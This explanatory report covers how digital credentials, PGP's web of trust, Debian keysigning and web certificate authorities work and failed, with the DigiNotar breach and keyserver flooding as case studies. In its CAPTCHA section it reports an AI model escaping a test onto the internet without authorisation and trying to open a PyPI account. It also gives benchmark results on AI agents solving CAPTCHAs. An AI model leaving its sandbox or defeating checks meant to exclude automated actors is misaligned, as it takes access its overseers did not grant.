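# Proving who is human online: lessons from earlier digital identity systems

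## What a digital credential can and cannot prove

A digital credential is a signed electronic statement, which strangers can check, about a person, a website or a device. A browser checks one every time it opens a secure page, and several governments put them on citizens' identity cards. Systems built on such statements since the early 1990s include PGP, a program for signing and encrypting email, the certificates that let a browser recognise a bank's website, the buttons that let someone sign in to a shop with a Google account, and national digital identities. Newer systems are meant to show that a human being, and not an AI system, is behind an account, or to record where a photograph came from. All of these systems use the same few techniques, and it is easy to infer more from a valid signature than it proves.

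### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of a private key, which the holder keeps secret and uses to make signatures, and a linked public key, which the holder shares so that anyone can check them. An example with tiny numbers uses RSA, a signature method from the 1970s that is still widely used. Suppose Maria, a pharmacist, has the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7. To sign the message "4", she raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the power 3 and take the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to 5 on the way, the check would still give 4, which would not match.

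The known way to work out Maria's 7 from her public key is to factor 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy. Real RSA keys use a number more than 600 digits long, far beyond anything anyone has factored. Real software also signs a hash, a short digest of fixed length, instead of the message itself, so the signature is the same length for a thousand-page file as for a single word.

The check proves only that the signer had the private key, 7. It doesn't prove that she is a pharmacist or that her name is Maria, so somebody else has to vouch for those facts. Suppose the national register of pharmacists does. A clerk looks at her passport and diploma, writes a statement that the public key (33, 3) belongs to Maria Lopez, licensed pharmacist, until 31 December, and signs it with the register's private key. The signed statement is a certificate, the most common kind of credential. The register is the issuer,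 Maria is the holder, and a wholesaler who accepts the certificate before selling her controlled drugs is the relying party.

### From enrolment to expiry

At enrolment, the issuer checks an applicant and issues the credential. Any mistake made then carries through to every later step. If a clerk accepts a forged diploma, the resulting certificate is cryptographically valid but contains false information.

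When Maria signs in, the wholesaler's computer sends her a new random number. Her computer signs it with her private key, which never leaves her machine. The wholesaler checks that signature with the public key in her certificate, then checks the register's signature on the certificate with the register's public key, which it already has. Because the number is different each time, an eavesdropper cannot sign in by replaying a recorded signature.

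Suppose a thief copies the private key from Maria's laptop. The wholesaler can't tell the thief's signatures from hers. The remedy is revocation, which means declaring a credential invalid before its expiry date. Maria reports the theft to the register, which adds her certificate to a public list of withdrawn ones. This works only if Maria notices the theft and the wholesaler checks the list. Otherwise, the thief can keep signing as Maria until her certificate expires on 31 December.

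Revocation also relies on victims to report misuse, but a holder who has sold or lent a credential doesn't want to report it. Partly for that reason, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, want issuers to make credentials expire or to re-check their holders regularly.

A thief who gets the register's private key can do far more damage, because he can issue certificates in any name. Withdrawing Maria's certificate does not stop him. Wholesalers have to stop accepting the register's key altogether, which means rejecting every honest pharmacist's certificate along with the forged ones.

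### Six claims that sound alike

Websites use the word "verified" loosely, and at least six different claims can hide behind it. Each can hold while its neighbour fails.

| The claim | A case in which it holds and the next one fails |
| --- | --- |
| This is the same key as before | A programmer signs every release of a program with one key, under the name Maria Lopez. Users can tell that the key behind release 9 is the key behind release 1. Anybody could have typed that name. |
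| This is a named person | The register has checked Maria's passport and her certificate is correct. A script on her computer signs in with it at three in the morning, while she sleeps. |
| This is some human | A man solves a picture puzzle to open an account on a review site. Then he solves forty more and opens forty more accounts. |
| This is a human not yet counted | Maria has enrolled once in a scheme that allows one credential per person. A program that she installed for another purpose finds the credential and files a public comment with it. |
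| This software acts for a human | Maria authorises an assistant program to post pictures for her shop. It posts one from an image generator, which no camera took. |
| This file came from that device | A camera signs a photograph as it takes it. The signature is valid and leaves open who pressed the shutter. |

Cryptography alone can show only that signatures came from the same key. Any other claim a credential makes depends on outside evidence, such as a clerk's check of a passport or a chip that a manufacturer sealed into a camera. A computer can make a new key pair in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, so a thousand keys may belong to a thousand people or to one.

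### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent participants. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is the standard treatment of the problem and deals with computer networks. Such a network might store a file on five machines so that no single failure loses it. If the five machines are one machine under five names, a single failure can still lose the file.

Douceur asked how participants could detect one attacker posing as many without a trusted authority. They might set a test that uses up resources, such as a puzzle that takes a computer a known amount of work, and admit every identity that passes. He proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can then pass as ρ participants. The test also has to reach everyone at the same moment, or the attacker can pass under one name and then reuse the same machine to pass under any number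 of others. Alternatively, existing participants might vouch for newcomers. But if q vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker who gets q false identities in can have them vouch for as many more as he likes.

He concluded that in a large system, only a central authority that certifies one identity per participant can stop the attack in practice. He did not explain how the authority would ensure that each participant gets only one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that this usually takes a manual or in-person process, and that the authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

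Star ratings, petitions and public comments on a government agency's draft rule are worth counting because each entry stands for a different person, though nobody needs to know which person. If the agency can tolerate one fake comment in ten, and each cheat can post a hundred, about one cheat per thousand participants is enough to spoil the count.

In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* (2026), DiResta uses "Sybil collapse" to describe what happens to such systems once one person can run a thousand convincing AI agents. One of her examples is the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, which dropped a new logo after an online backlash. One analysis estimated that 44.5% of posts in the first 24 hours were automated. Estimates varied, and real people disliked the logo too, so the number of complaints was a poor guide to how many people objected.

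### How services used to infer that someone was human

Most services have never had a credential to check, so they have inferred from behaviour that a user is human. The best-known test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In Douceur's terms, it is a test of a resource, human attention, and no one person has vastly more of it than another. Once a program can solve the puzzle, the number an attacker can solve depends on their computing budget instead.

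*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces how designers went from distorted letters to picture grids to small logic games as software caught up. In its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved a puzzle about selecting animals on the first attempt every time, and a harder one based on bingo 80–90% of the time. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through ten kinds of puzzle in a simulated browser. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages and 62% of the harder versions. The researchers also checked how the models reached each answer, with rules for things like plausible clicks and drags. On the eight kinds of puzzle that had such rules, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and no model scored above 45%. Most of Opus 4.6's failures were correct answers reached in a way that broke the rules, whereas six of the other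 seven models lost more to wrong answers. These results date from June 2026, and labs have released stronger models since.

Reports from the autumn conflict on whether AI models can solve CAPTCHAs. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got onto the internet without authorisation during a test and tried to open an account at PyPI, the public index of Python software, but could not solve a CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the model went over the same shapes until the puzzle expired. It also cites unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of a game made of mock CAPTCHAs. Schneier says he doesn't know what to believe.

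New designs can reopen the gap for a while. Liu and colleagues built 27 families of puzzle that people nearly always solved and that leading agents solved less than one time in ten. But new puzzles can also be hard for people. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype on 16 challenges, using images with hidden figures. Three AI models averaged 21%, but the human participants scored only 66%. A program with a 21% success rate would get through about two times in three if it could make five independent attempts. Even a flawless CAPTCHA would show only that some human was there at that moment, so it would not stop the man with forty-one accounts.

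Phone numbers looked better than free email addresses for counting people, because a SIM card costs money. Most platforms now text a one-time code to a new user's phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index of the price of buying such a code from someone else, covering more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The University of Cambridge, which launched the index, describes the suppliers as SIM farms that mass-produce fake accounts. *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), in The Star, lists average prices from $0.08 for Facebook and $0.10 for X to $1.02 for WhatsApp. At $0.08 each, the codes for a thousand Facebook accounts cost about $80.

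The market for online accounts existed before AI, but AI has made the accounts cheaper to use once bought. Adler and colleagues observed in 2024 that reliance on human labour had limited deceptive campaigns, but a language model can now write the posts for a thousand accounts.

Other services ask for a selfie with an identity document. Adler and colleagues warned that software could already produce a realistic picture of anyone holding a supposed driving licence, and that criminals could buy photographs of people holding up their passports. A detector of AI images can't catch a bought photograph, because the photograph is genuine. Live video was harder to fake until software could animate a false face in real time. DiResta recounts how an employee of Arup, a London engineering company, wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with deepfakes of his finance chief and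 several colleagues. These checks are also intrusive, because a site that only needs to check whether a visitor is human ends up with a copy of her passport.

In April 2026, Google announced in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) that websites can ask a suspicious visitor to scan a QR code, with the aim of making automated fraud uneconomic. CyberInsider reports that critics say this shuts out anyone without Google-approved devices and software. DiResta raises a further problem with hardware checks in general, which is that they authenticate a device rather than a person.

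### Counting people without naming them

A certificate like Maria's creates a privacy problem, because if she shows it to both the wholesaler and a patients' forum, the two can compare records and find the same key. A credential provides unlinkability if they cannot connect the two uses, even with the issuer's help.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If you were guessing, you would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the balls differ, but he doesn't learn which one is red.

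Credentials use a mathematical method similar to this game. Maria's software proves that it holds an unexpired statement signed by an accepted issuer, without showing the statement or the signature. It can also compute a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the name of the service. The forum receives the same pseudonym each time she returns, so it can count her once, while a review site receives a different one that nobody can link to the first. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential that combines these features with a limit of one credential per person per issuer and shows only that its holder is a person.

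A digital credential is only as reliable as the enrolment behind it. If an issuer enrols the same person twice, that person has two valid credentials. Unlinkable credentials are also harder to revoke, because nobody can trace a stolen one from one misuse to the next, and designers have to find a way to block it without identifying its owner.

### Four questions for any system

Digital identity systems of the past thirty years differ greatly in their cryptography and in who runs them, but we can compare them by asking four questions.

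1. Who gains by adopting it? A credential is useless until relying parties ask for it, and they have little reason to ask unless it solves a problem of their own at a cost that their users will put up with.
2. What does enrolment check? The answer decides which of the six claims the credential can support, whatever its promoters call it.
3. What happens after a compromise? It matters who finds out and how soon, and whether the damage stops at one holder or reaches everyone whom the issuer ever enrolled.
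4. How does anyone withdraw a bad credential? Someone has to have both the power and a reason to revoke it, and relying parties have to look before they accept it.

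## PGP: users who certify each other's keys

Maria's certificate was useful because wholesalers already trusted the register that signed it. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, has no register. Any user can act as an issuer by checking that a key belongs to the person named on it, then signing the key and the name together with her own private key. If enough people do this, their signatures form a web of trust, and two users who have never met may find a chain of acquaintances that connects them.

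Hansen, a volunteer for GnuPG, the free program that most PGP users run, gives an example in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*. He has confirmed in person which key belongs to his friend John Hawley, and Hawley has done the same with H. Peter Anvin. To write to Anvin, Hansen searches a keyserver, a public directory where anyone can upload a key under any name. If he finds several keys under Anvin's name, he picks the one that Hawley signed.

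### When the software accepts a stranger's key

Hawley's signature is evidence that the key is Anvin's, but Hansen still has to decide how carefully Hawley checks keys. PGP therefore keeps two ratings for every key in a user's collection (Whitten and Tygar, 1999, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*). Validity is how sure the user is that the key belongs to the named person. Trust is how much the user trusts that person to certify other keys. Someone with a high trust rating is called a trusted introducer. Users set the trust ratings by hand, and the ratings stay on their own computers.

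GnuPG then uses trust to decide whether a key is valid. According to *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, by Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, GnuPG by default accepts a key if the user fully trusts every introducer on one path to it, or if at least three separate paths lead to it. No path may be more than five keys long.

Suppose Ana has checked Ben's key herself. Ben has signed Carla's key, Carla has signed David's, David has signed Elif's and Elif has signed Farid's. Farid's is the fifth key from Ana, so the rule reaches no further, and she is relying on four introducers. If each of them would turn away an impostor nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four would do so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The result depends heavily on how careful people are:

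| Introducers on the path | Each 99% careful | Each 90% careful | Each 70% careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 34% |
| 4 | 96% | 66% | 24% |

Extra paths make up for much of this. If three introducers who are each 70% careful have all signed a key directly, an impostor had to fool all three, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Three separate paths of four introducers, each 90% careful, raise the 66% to 96%. But the arithmetic assumes that introducers check independently. If three of them glanced at the same card in the same queue, their signatures may be worth little more than one.

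Ana also has to rate Elif, whom she has never met. Ulrich and colleagues consider it infeasible for a user to rate everyone in the web, and think people can judge only short paths through their own contacts. The manual ratings protect Ana from a Sybil attack. An attacker can make ten thousand keys that all sign one another, but none of them affects her unless she has chosen to trust some of them. The web of trust can't be used to count people, though, since many users honestly hold several keys. Later networks such as BrightID, Idena and Vouch are meant to count unique people by vouching.

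### What a newcomer got

Whitten and Tygar tested whether ordinary people could use PGP. They recruited twelve experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each played a volunteer on a political campaign who had to use PGP 5.0 to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five colleagues. The participants had the manuals and 90 minutes, and could email questions to the colleagues, played by the experimenter.

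Four of the twelve succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of those thought the software had encrypted it. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the recipients couldn't read it. One participant made new key pairs for all five colleagues. Eight fetched the right public keys from a keyserver, but only three of them wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine, and none of the three used the validity and trust ratings. So even the participants who learned to encrypt mostly skipped checking the keys, which the web of trust depends on.

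That test was small, with twelve people using one version of one program, but participants in a 2015 study of Mailvelope, a newer PGP tool for webmail, also had trouble. They worked in pairs, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine pairs that failed had even managed to exchange public keys.

Ulrich and colleagues measured the web of trust using a December 2009 copy of the public keyservers' database, which held 2,725,504 keys. Only 325,410 of them, about 12%, were valid and had signed another key or received a signature. The largest set of these in which every key could be reached from every other through signatures had 44,952 members, or 14% of the web and under 2% of all the keys on the servers.

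A newcomer who generated and uploaded a key joined the 88% outside the large set, with no chain of signatures linking her key to anyone else's in either direction. Exchanging signatures with one member of the large set would have put her inside it, but she had to find a member and meet him. In *I'm giving up on PGP*, Valsorda says he travelled two hours by train to meet the nearest willing user in Italy.

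Even within the large set, most keys had only one or two signatures, so they could not meet GnuPG's three-path rule and had to be verified through a single chain. The average distance between keys ranged from four to seven steps, while GnuPG allowed at most five. These figures are also best cases, because they assume that users trust every introducer along the way. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature early from a member of the large set or from an organisation that certified keys in bulk, such as the German publisher Heise, which in effect acted as an issuer in a system meant to work without them.

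Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had a well-connected key, attended key-signing parties on several continents and organised a couple himself. He writes that he never managed to validate a key through the web of trust, and that he received at most two encrypted emails a year.

### Two hours of passports

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers have built since 1993, had better reason than most to take signatures seriously, because any of its developers can upload software, unsupervised, that will end up on millions of computers. Each upload must carry the developer's PGP signature. Developers certified each other's keys at key-signing parties, usually at the annual conference.

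At a 2005 key-signing party in Finland, more than 200 people, each with a passport and a printed list of keys, moved along a folded line, face to face, so that each person could check everyone else. Wolf recalls in *What defines an identity?* (2014) that this took over two hours and that by the end nobody was checking anything, because people assumed somebody else in the line would report any problem.

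The next party took place on 19 May 2006 in Oaxtepec, Mexico. Partway through, the developer Martin Krafft started showing an identity card from the Transnational Republic, a state that does not exist. According to Krafft (2006), up to 120 people on the list saw it, and about one in ten noticed and asked about it. He had tried the same thing at two earlier events, with similar results. Dozens agreed to sign his key. Another developer, Manoj Srivastava, denounced the experiment as bad faith, and others replied by blaming the nine in ten who had accepted the card.

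The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. The card carried Krafft's real name, and many of the people who accepted it had known him for years. At least one participant had silently marked the keys he would not sign, so someone who did not object did not necessarily sign. Even so, a stranger with an invented name would have met the same tired people. When participants rely on each other to check identities, their signatures are far from independent checks.

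Debian changed the format of keysigning at its 2007 conference, according to Wolf and Quiroga (2018) in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, though Wolf had earlier written that the old style lasted a couple of years longer. Participants now confirm together that they all hold the same list of keys, then seek each other out over the following days and talk before they sign. In its 2008 instructions, *Keysigning @ DebConf8*, Debian split people into two groups and warned them not to bring "very old, doubtful or easy-to-fake documents". People collect fewer signatures this way, but Wolf and Quiroga think each one means more.

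Krafft's more basic objection was that Debian needed to know that the person uploading today was the person it had admitted years ago, not what was on their birth certificate. He argued that a signature from someone who knew that person was better evidence of this than a passport. Debian has since moved some way towards his view. It currently asks that two existing members sign an applicant's key, but it accepts endorsements from members as an alternative and allows pseudonyms in some circumstances.

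### Servers that never delete

If a thief copies a PGP private key, only its owner can revoke it, by signing a revocation statement and publishing it on a keyserver. Correspondents learn of the revocation when they next refresh their copies of the key. An owner who has lost the private key can't sign the statement, unless he made one in advance. Whitten and Tygar asked their three most successful participants to prepare such a statement. One revoked a test key instead, one revoked her real key and then wrote that she didn't know what to do next, and one ignored the request. In the 2009 snapshot, owners had revoked about 100,000 of the 2.7 million keys. Another 417,000 had expired, and nobody can tell how many of the rest were abandoned.

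PGP has no central issuer, so a stolen key endangers only its holder and the people whose chains of trust pass through that holder. But revocation depended on the keyservers, and an attack in June 2019 showed how easily they could fail.

In the early 1990s, the designers of PGP's key servers feared that a repressive government would force an operator to swap or remove keys, so they built servers that only add information. The servers regularly compare their contents, and if one has lost a record, the others restore it. Anyone could also attach a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's consent.

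An unknown attacker generated tens of thousands of throwaway keys, used each to sign the keys of Hansen and another well-known PGP developer, Daniel Kahn Gillmor, and uploaded the results. Hansen's key ended up with almost 150,000 signatures and Gillmor's with about 55,000, which brought Gillmor's to 17 megabytes. Valsorda reports in *Hello World, and OpenPGP Is Broken* that loading Gillmor's key took more than ten minutes of computing time, and that listing the keys on his machine then took another minute each time. The attack involved no code-breaking, and Valsorda thought a short script could have done it.

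Certificate flooding also hid revocations from some users, because a user whose software can't load a flooded key can't find out that its owner has revoked it (Gillmor, *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*).

If one operator deleted the junk, the next comparison would bring it back, so all the operators had to change their software together to fix the problem. Hansen writes that nobody in the keyserver community felt qualified to overhaul the program, a proof of concept from a doctoral thesis, and that nobody had authority over the volunteers who ran it. Valsorda doubts that nobody had authority, because somebody controlled the server pool's shared internet address and could presumably have dropped the servers that did not upgrade. Developers had known of the weakness for a decade, and in 2010 one European operator had shut down after a user sued to have his email address deleted, as Hansen recounts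 in a companion note, *SKS Keyserver Network Attack*.

GnuPG's developers released a version that ignores every key signature it receives from a keyserver. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, confirms email addresses and distributes revocations but leaves out the signatures that users make on each other's keys. These changes stopped the flooding, but they also removed the web of trust from the main channel through which strangers could have used it. Valsorda expected the new server to become a trusted authority on which key belongs to which address, the kind of central body PGP was designed to avoid.

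### What the audit of PyPI found

Checking that nobody had altered a downloaded program eventually overtook private email as the main use of PGP. PyPI, the Python package index, let developers upload PGP signatures with their packages until May 2023. Stufft explained why it stopped that month in *Removing PGP from PyPI*.

Over three years, 1,069 keys produced about 50,000 signatures. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public keyserver. Nearly half of the remaining 750 or so had expired or had no properly attached identity. That left about 385 keys, or 36% of the total. This count was generous, since a key could pass without any chain of introducers leading to it. Even if those 385 keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in the period.

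Stufft concluded that continued support was "no longer defensible". Some developers replied that PyPI was partly responsible for the low numbers because it had played down the feature for years and removed signatures from its web pages. In the discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one of them called PGP signatures the only well-supported way to verify a package's publisher. Barker (2023) agreed that the system had major problems, but denied that it was "worse than useless" and objected to dropping it before a replacement was ready. Both points are fair, but most of the keys still could not be checked.

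### A keyring with a gatekeeper

Debian did far better with the same software. In December 2016, the public keyservers held more than four million keys, while Debian's active keyrings held about 1,500. Wolf and Quiroga call the Debian system a curated web of trust. Members still sign each other's keys, but a key gives access only after a small team adds it to the official keyring, which the team updates about once a month. In *Learning from our keyring*, Wolf reports that 82–89% of Debian's keys are all linked to one another, compared with the 14% that Ulrich and colleagues found in the public web. Adoption was not a problem because developers need a key to upload software or vote.

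In January 2015 the team used its power to remove keys on about a quarter of Debian's developers. In 2009, close to 90% of the project's keys had been 1,024 bits long, a size that a medium-sized organisation might soon be able to break. Repeated reminders persuaded only some owners to switch to longer keys, so in July 2014 the team gave the rest six months to do so. It then removed every short key that was left, which cut off 252 developers. Two and a half years later, 167 of them had still not come back with a new key.

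Wolf and Quiroga believe that most of these people had already stopped contributing. When Debian later gave developers a simple way to declare themselves inactive, twenty did so in the first month, and sixteen of them had held short keys. If Wolf and Quiroga are right, the deadline also removed unused credentials that a thief could have used for years without the owner noticing. A PGP key on the public servers has no such deadline unless its owner sets one.

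The change also made work for active members. A new key starts with no signatures, so each developer had to meet colleagues again to collect new ones. The best-connected people moved first, and from 2010 the map of who had signed whom slowly split into two groups, one of new keys and one of old. Valsorda makes the same complaint about PGP generally, arguing that signatures that take years to collect encourage people to keep a key even when they suspect that someone has stolen it.

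It's hard to see how Debian's system could grow to the size of the public web. It relies on one archive that checks the keys, members who meet every year, and a team that effectively acts as an issuer and is willing to lock out a quarter of the project.

### The case for keeping it

Debian and the Linux kernel are the main places where the web of trust is still in practical use in 2026. PGP signatures that don't rely on a web of trust are much more common, and Linux distributions use them to check software. *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes the response when Python's security developer proposed to stop signing Python itself with PGP. The replacement, sigstore, lets a developer sign in through a provider such as GitHub or Google and issues a short-lived certificate. Fedora's maintainer objected that its packaging process checked the PGP signature and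 that sigstore lacked features it needed. Debian's maintainer admitted that Debian had never got round to checking the signature.

PGP's defenders mainly argue that it lets each user decide whom to trust, while sigstore makes users trust a few large companies, which can change their terms or obey a government order. One reader of Brockmeier's article argued that a web of trust lets people reject a bad key even when a government wants them to accept it. Another answered that a thief can use a stolen PGP key in secret more or less indefinitely, while big providers watch for suspicious logins and can demand a second proof of identity. The first reader's argument is strong for a community that maintains its own list of keys, but the measurements of 2009 and 2023 suggest that few people outside such a community could have verified a stranger's key anyway.

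After intruders broke into their servers in 2011, the Linux kernel developers adopted the principle that trust belongs with developers and never with the machines that host the code, according to the kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, relied less on signatures. He had checked a few after the break-in, but Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* quotes him as saying that he was reassured most by reading the changes and emails and seeing people act as he expected. Since the keyserver attacks of 2019, the project has kept its own collection of keys. A new developer needs signatures from two others, and one man, Konstantin Ryabitsev, maintains the collection by hand.

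Some of the Linux kernel's supporters now want to replace its web of trust. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* argues that the web works only if everyone can see who has vouched for whom, and that manually maintained keys can't serve tens of thousands of other projects. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), presented in October, proposes keeping the vouching but hiding the relationships. The plan is partly a response to the attack on XZ, a widely used Linux utility. Someone using a fake identity spent two years earning the right to maintain the program, then nearly got malicious code into computers around the world.

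## Web certificates: how they spread and what happened when issuers failed

Browser makers decided for their users whose certificates to trust, whereas PGP had left each user to decide whose signatures counted. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, added encryption in the mid-1990s so that people would feel safe typing a credit card number into a web page. It also built in a list of companies whose certificates the browser would accept, and every major browser has used such a list since.

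### From the browser's list to a website

A certificate authority (CA) is a company or body that issues certificates that browsers accept. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each maintain a root store, a list of the CAs their software trusts. The list comes with the browser or operating system, and hardly anyone looks at it. The journalist MK writes in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* that roughly a hundred organisations are trusted by every major browser.

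A CA usually keeps its root key, the one on the list, offline. It uses that key to certify a few intermediate keys, which it uses day to day to sign certificates for websites. When a customer opens her bank's page, the bank's server sends two certificates. One ties the bank's public key to its web address and is signed with an intermediate key. The other ties that intermediate key to the CA and is signed with the root key. The browser checks both signatures and expiry dates, compares the name in the bank's certificate with the address she typed, and looks for the root on its list. The server also has to sign some fresh data with its private key, as Maria did for the wholesaler.

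A browser's list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs) doesn't tie a CA to any country or customer. A bank may buy its certificate from a Dutch company, but browsers will accept one for the same address from any other CA on the list, so a break-in at any of them puts the bank at risk. If each of a hundred CAs had a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The bank can publish a record naming the CAs it uses, and since 2017 every CA has had to check for that record before issuing a certificate. This prevents honest mistakes, but an intruder inside a CA can skip the check, and browsers don't repeat it.

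### How encryption became normal

HTTPS, the encrypted way of loading a web page, requires a certificate. In Chrome, HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). In Firefox, it rose from below 30% to about 80% worldwide in roughly five years and has stayed there, with the United States close to 95%, according to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2025). ISRG is the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that began issuing free certificates in September 2015.

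Before Let's Encrypt, most site owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt automated the process. A program on the web server requests a certificate for, say, shop.example. Let's Encrypt sends back a random string, the program places it at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it. A matching string shows that whoever runs the program controls the site, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate within seconds. The program later renews it in the same way.

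W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let’s Encrypt for websites* (2026) put Let's Encrypt's share at 60.7% of all websites in January 2026. But most page loads go to a small number of very large sites that could always afford a certificate, so Let's Encrypt can't explain the whole rise in encrypted page loads. Aas (2025), ISRG's director, acknowledges in *A Note from our Executive Director* that ISRG can't claim all the credit.

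Browser makers and search engines were pushing sites to encrypt their pages at the same time. In August 2014, Google began to rank encrypted pages slightly higher in search results, though it said this affected fewer than 1% of searches. In January 2017, Chrome started to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

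These changes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed, but progress stalled after 2020 even though certificates were still free. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies behind most of the remaining unencrypted page loads and found that for many of them, switching wasn't especially hard but had never received attention. Free certificates removed the cost, and warnings probably did more than search ranking to get the attention of owners who had no other reason to act. In October 2026, Chrome went further and began to ask users' permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

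Web certificates required nothing of visitors, who did not have to understand keys, meet a stranger with a passport or rate an introducer. The people in Whitten and Tygar's PGP test would have used certificates correctly without knowing it.

The drawback of this ease is that most certificates prove very little. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls a web address, so a fraudster who registers an address resembling a bank's can get a certificate for it. Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate reseller, counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name, issued between January 2016 and early March 2017, and estimated that about 97% of them were for phishing sites. The connection to such a site is properly encrypted, but the criminal running the site can read whatever visitors send.

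### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government's online services. After an intruder broke in during the summer of 2011, the security company Fox-IT investigated, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) presents the findings.

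The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June. At least one of them ran software with a known vulnerability. From there he moved into the office network, and on 1 July he reached the protected segment that held the CA servers. That segment had no direct connection to the internet, so he tunnelled his traffic through machines he already controlled. He first tried to make a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July.

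DigiNotar kept its private keys in a dedicated hardware device, and an employee had to insert a smartcard to activate them. If the intruder could get the device to sign while a key was active, he didn't need to steal the key. Log entries show that some servers were producing signed revocation lists automatically, which they could do only with an active key.

Fox-IT found 531 false certificates for 53 names and considered the list incomplete. The intruder had taken over all eight CA servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on the same machines.

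DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it showed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they could find and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem. They did not warn the public, and they had missed a certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com.

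In August, an attacker used that certificate to spy on people in Iran. He probably planted false entries in the servers that translate web addresses into numerical ones, so that people who tried to reach Google arrived at a machine he controlled. Most browsers accepted the DigiNotar certificate that machine presented, so he could read users' traffic or collect their passwords. Investigators could estimate the number of victims because many browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Those checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people is less certain, since several can share one address and some old browsers never checked.

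An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack on 28 August, 49 days after the DigiNotar certificate was issued, when he asked on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome. Google had added an extra check to Chrome for certificates on its own sites, and the DigiNotar certificate failed it. Chrome would have accepted the certificate if the attacker had impersonated a site without such a check.

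DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On 3 September, the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company and appointed its own director. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then removed it from their lists. Fox-IT found that the intruder could have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, and every legitimate customer needed a new one. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

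The intruder had also left a text signature on one of the CA servers, and investigators recognized it from a break-in at another issuer, Comodo, in March that year.

### Certificate Transparency

Google could have spotted the false certificate on 10 July if DigiNotar had been required to publish it. Soon after the attack, the Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed Certificate Transparency, a system that would force CAs to publish the certificates they issue.

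1. Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a draft to several public logs. Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt are among the organisations that run them.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser looks for them when it connects. Chrome requires timestamps from at least two logs and rejects a new certificate that lacks them. Google introduced this rule for all new certificates in April 2018, Apple followed that October, and Mozilla added it to Firefox in 2025.
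5. Site owners, or monitoring services that they hire, search the logs for their own addresses.

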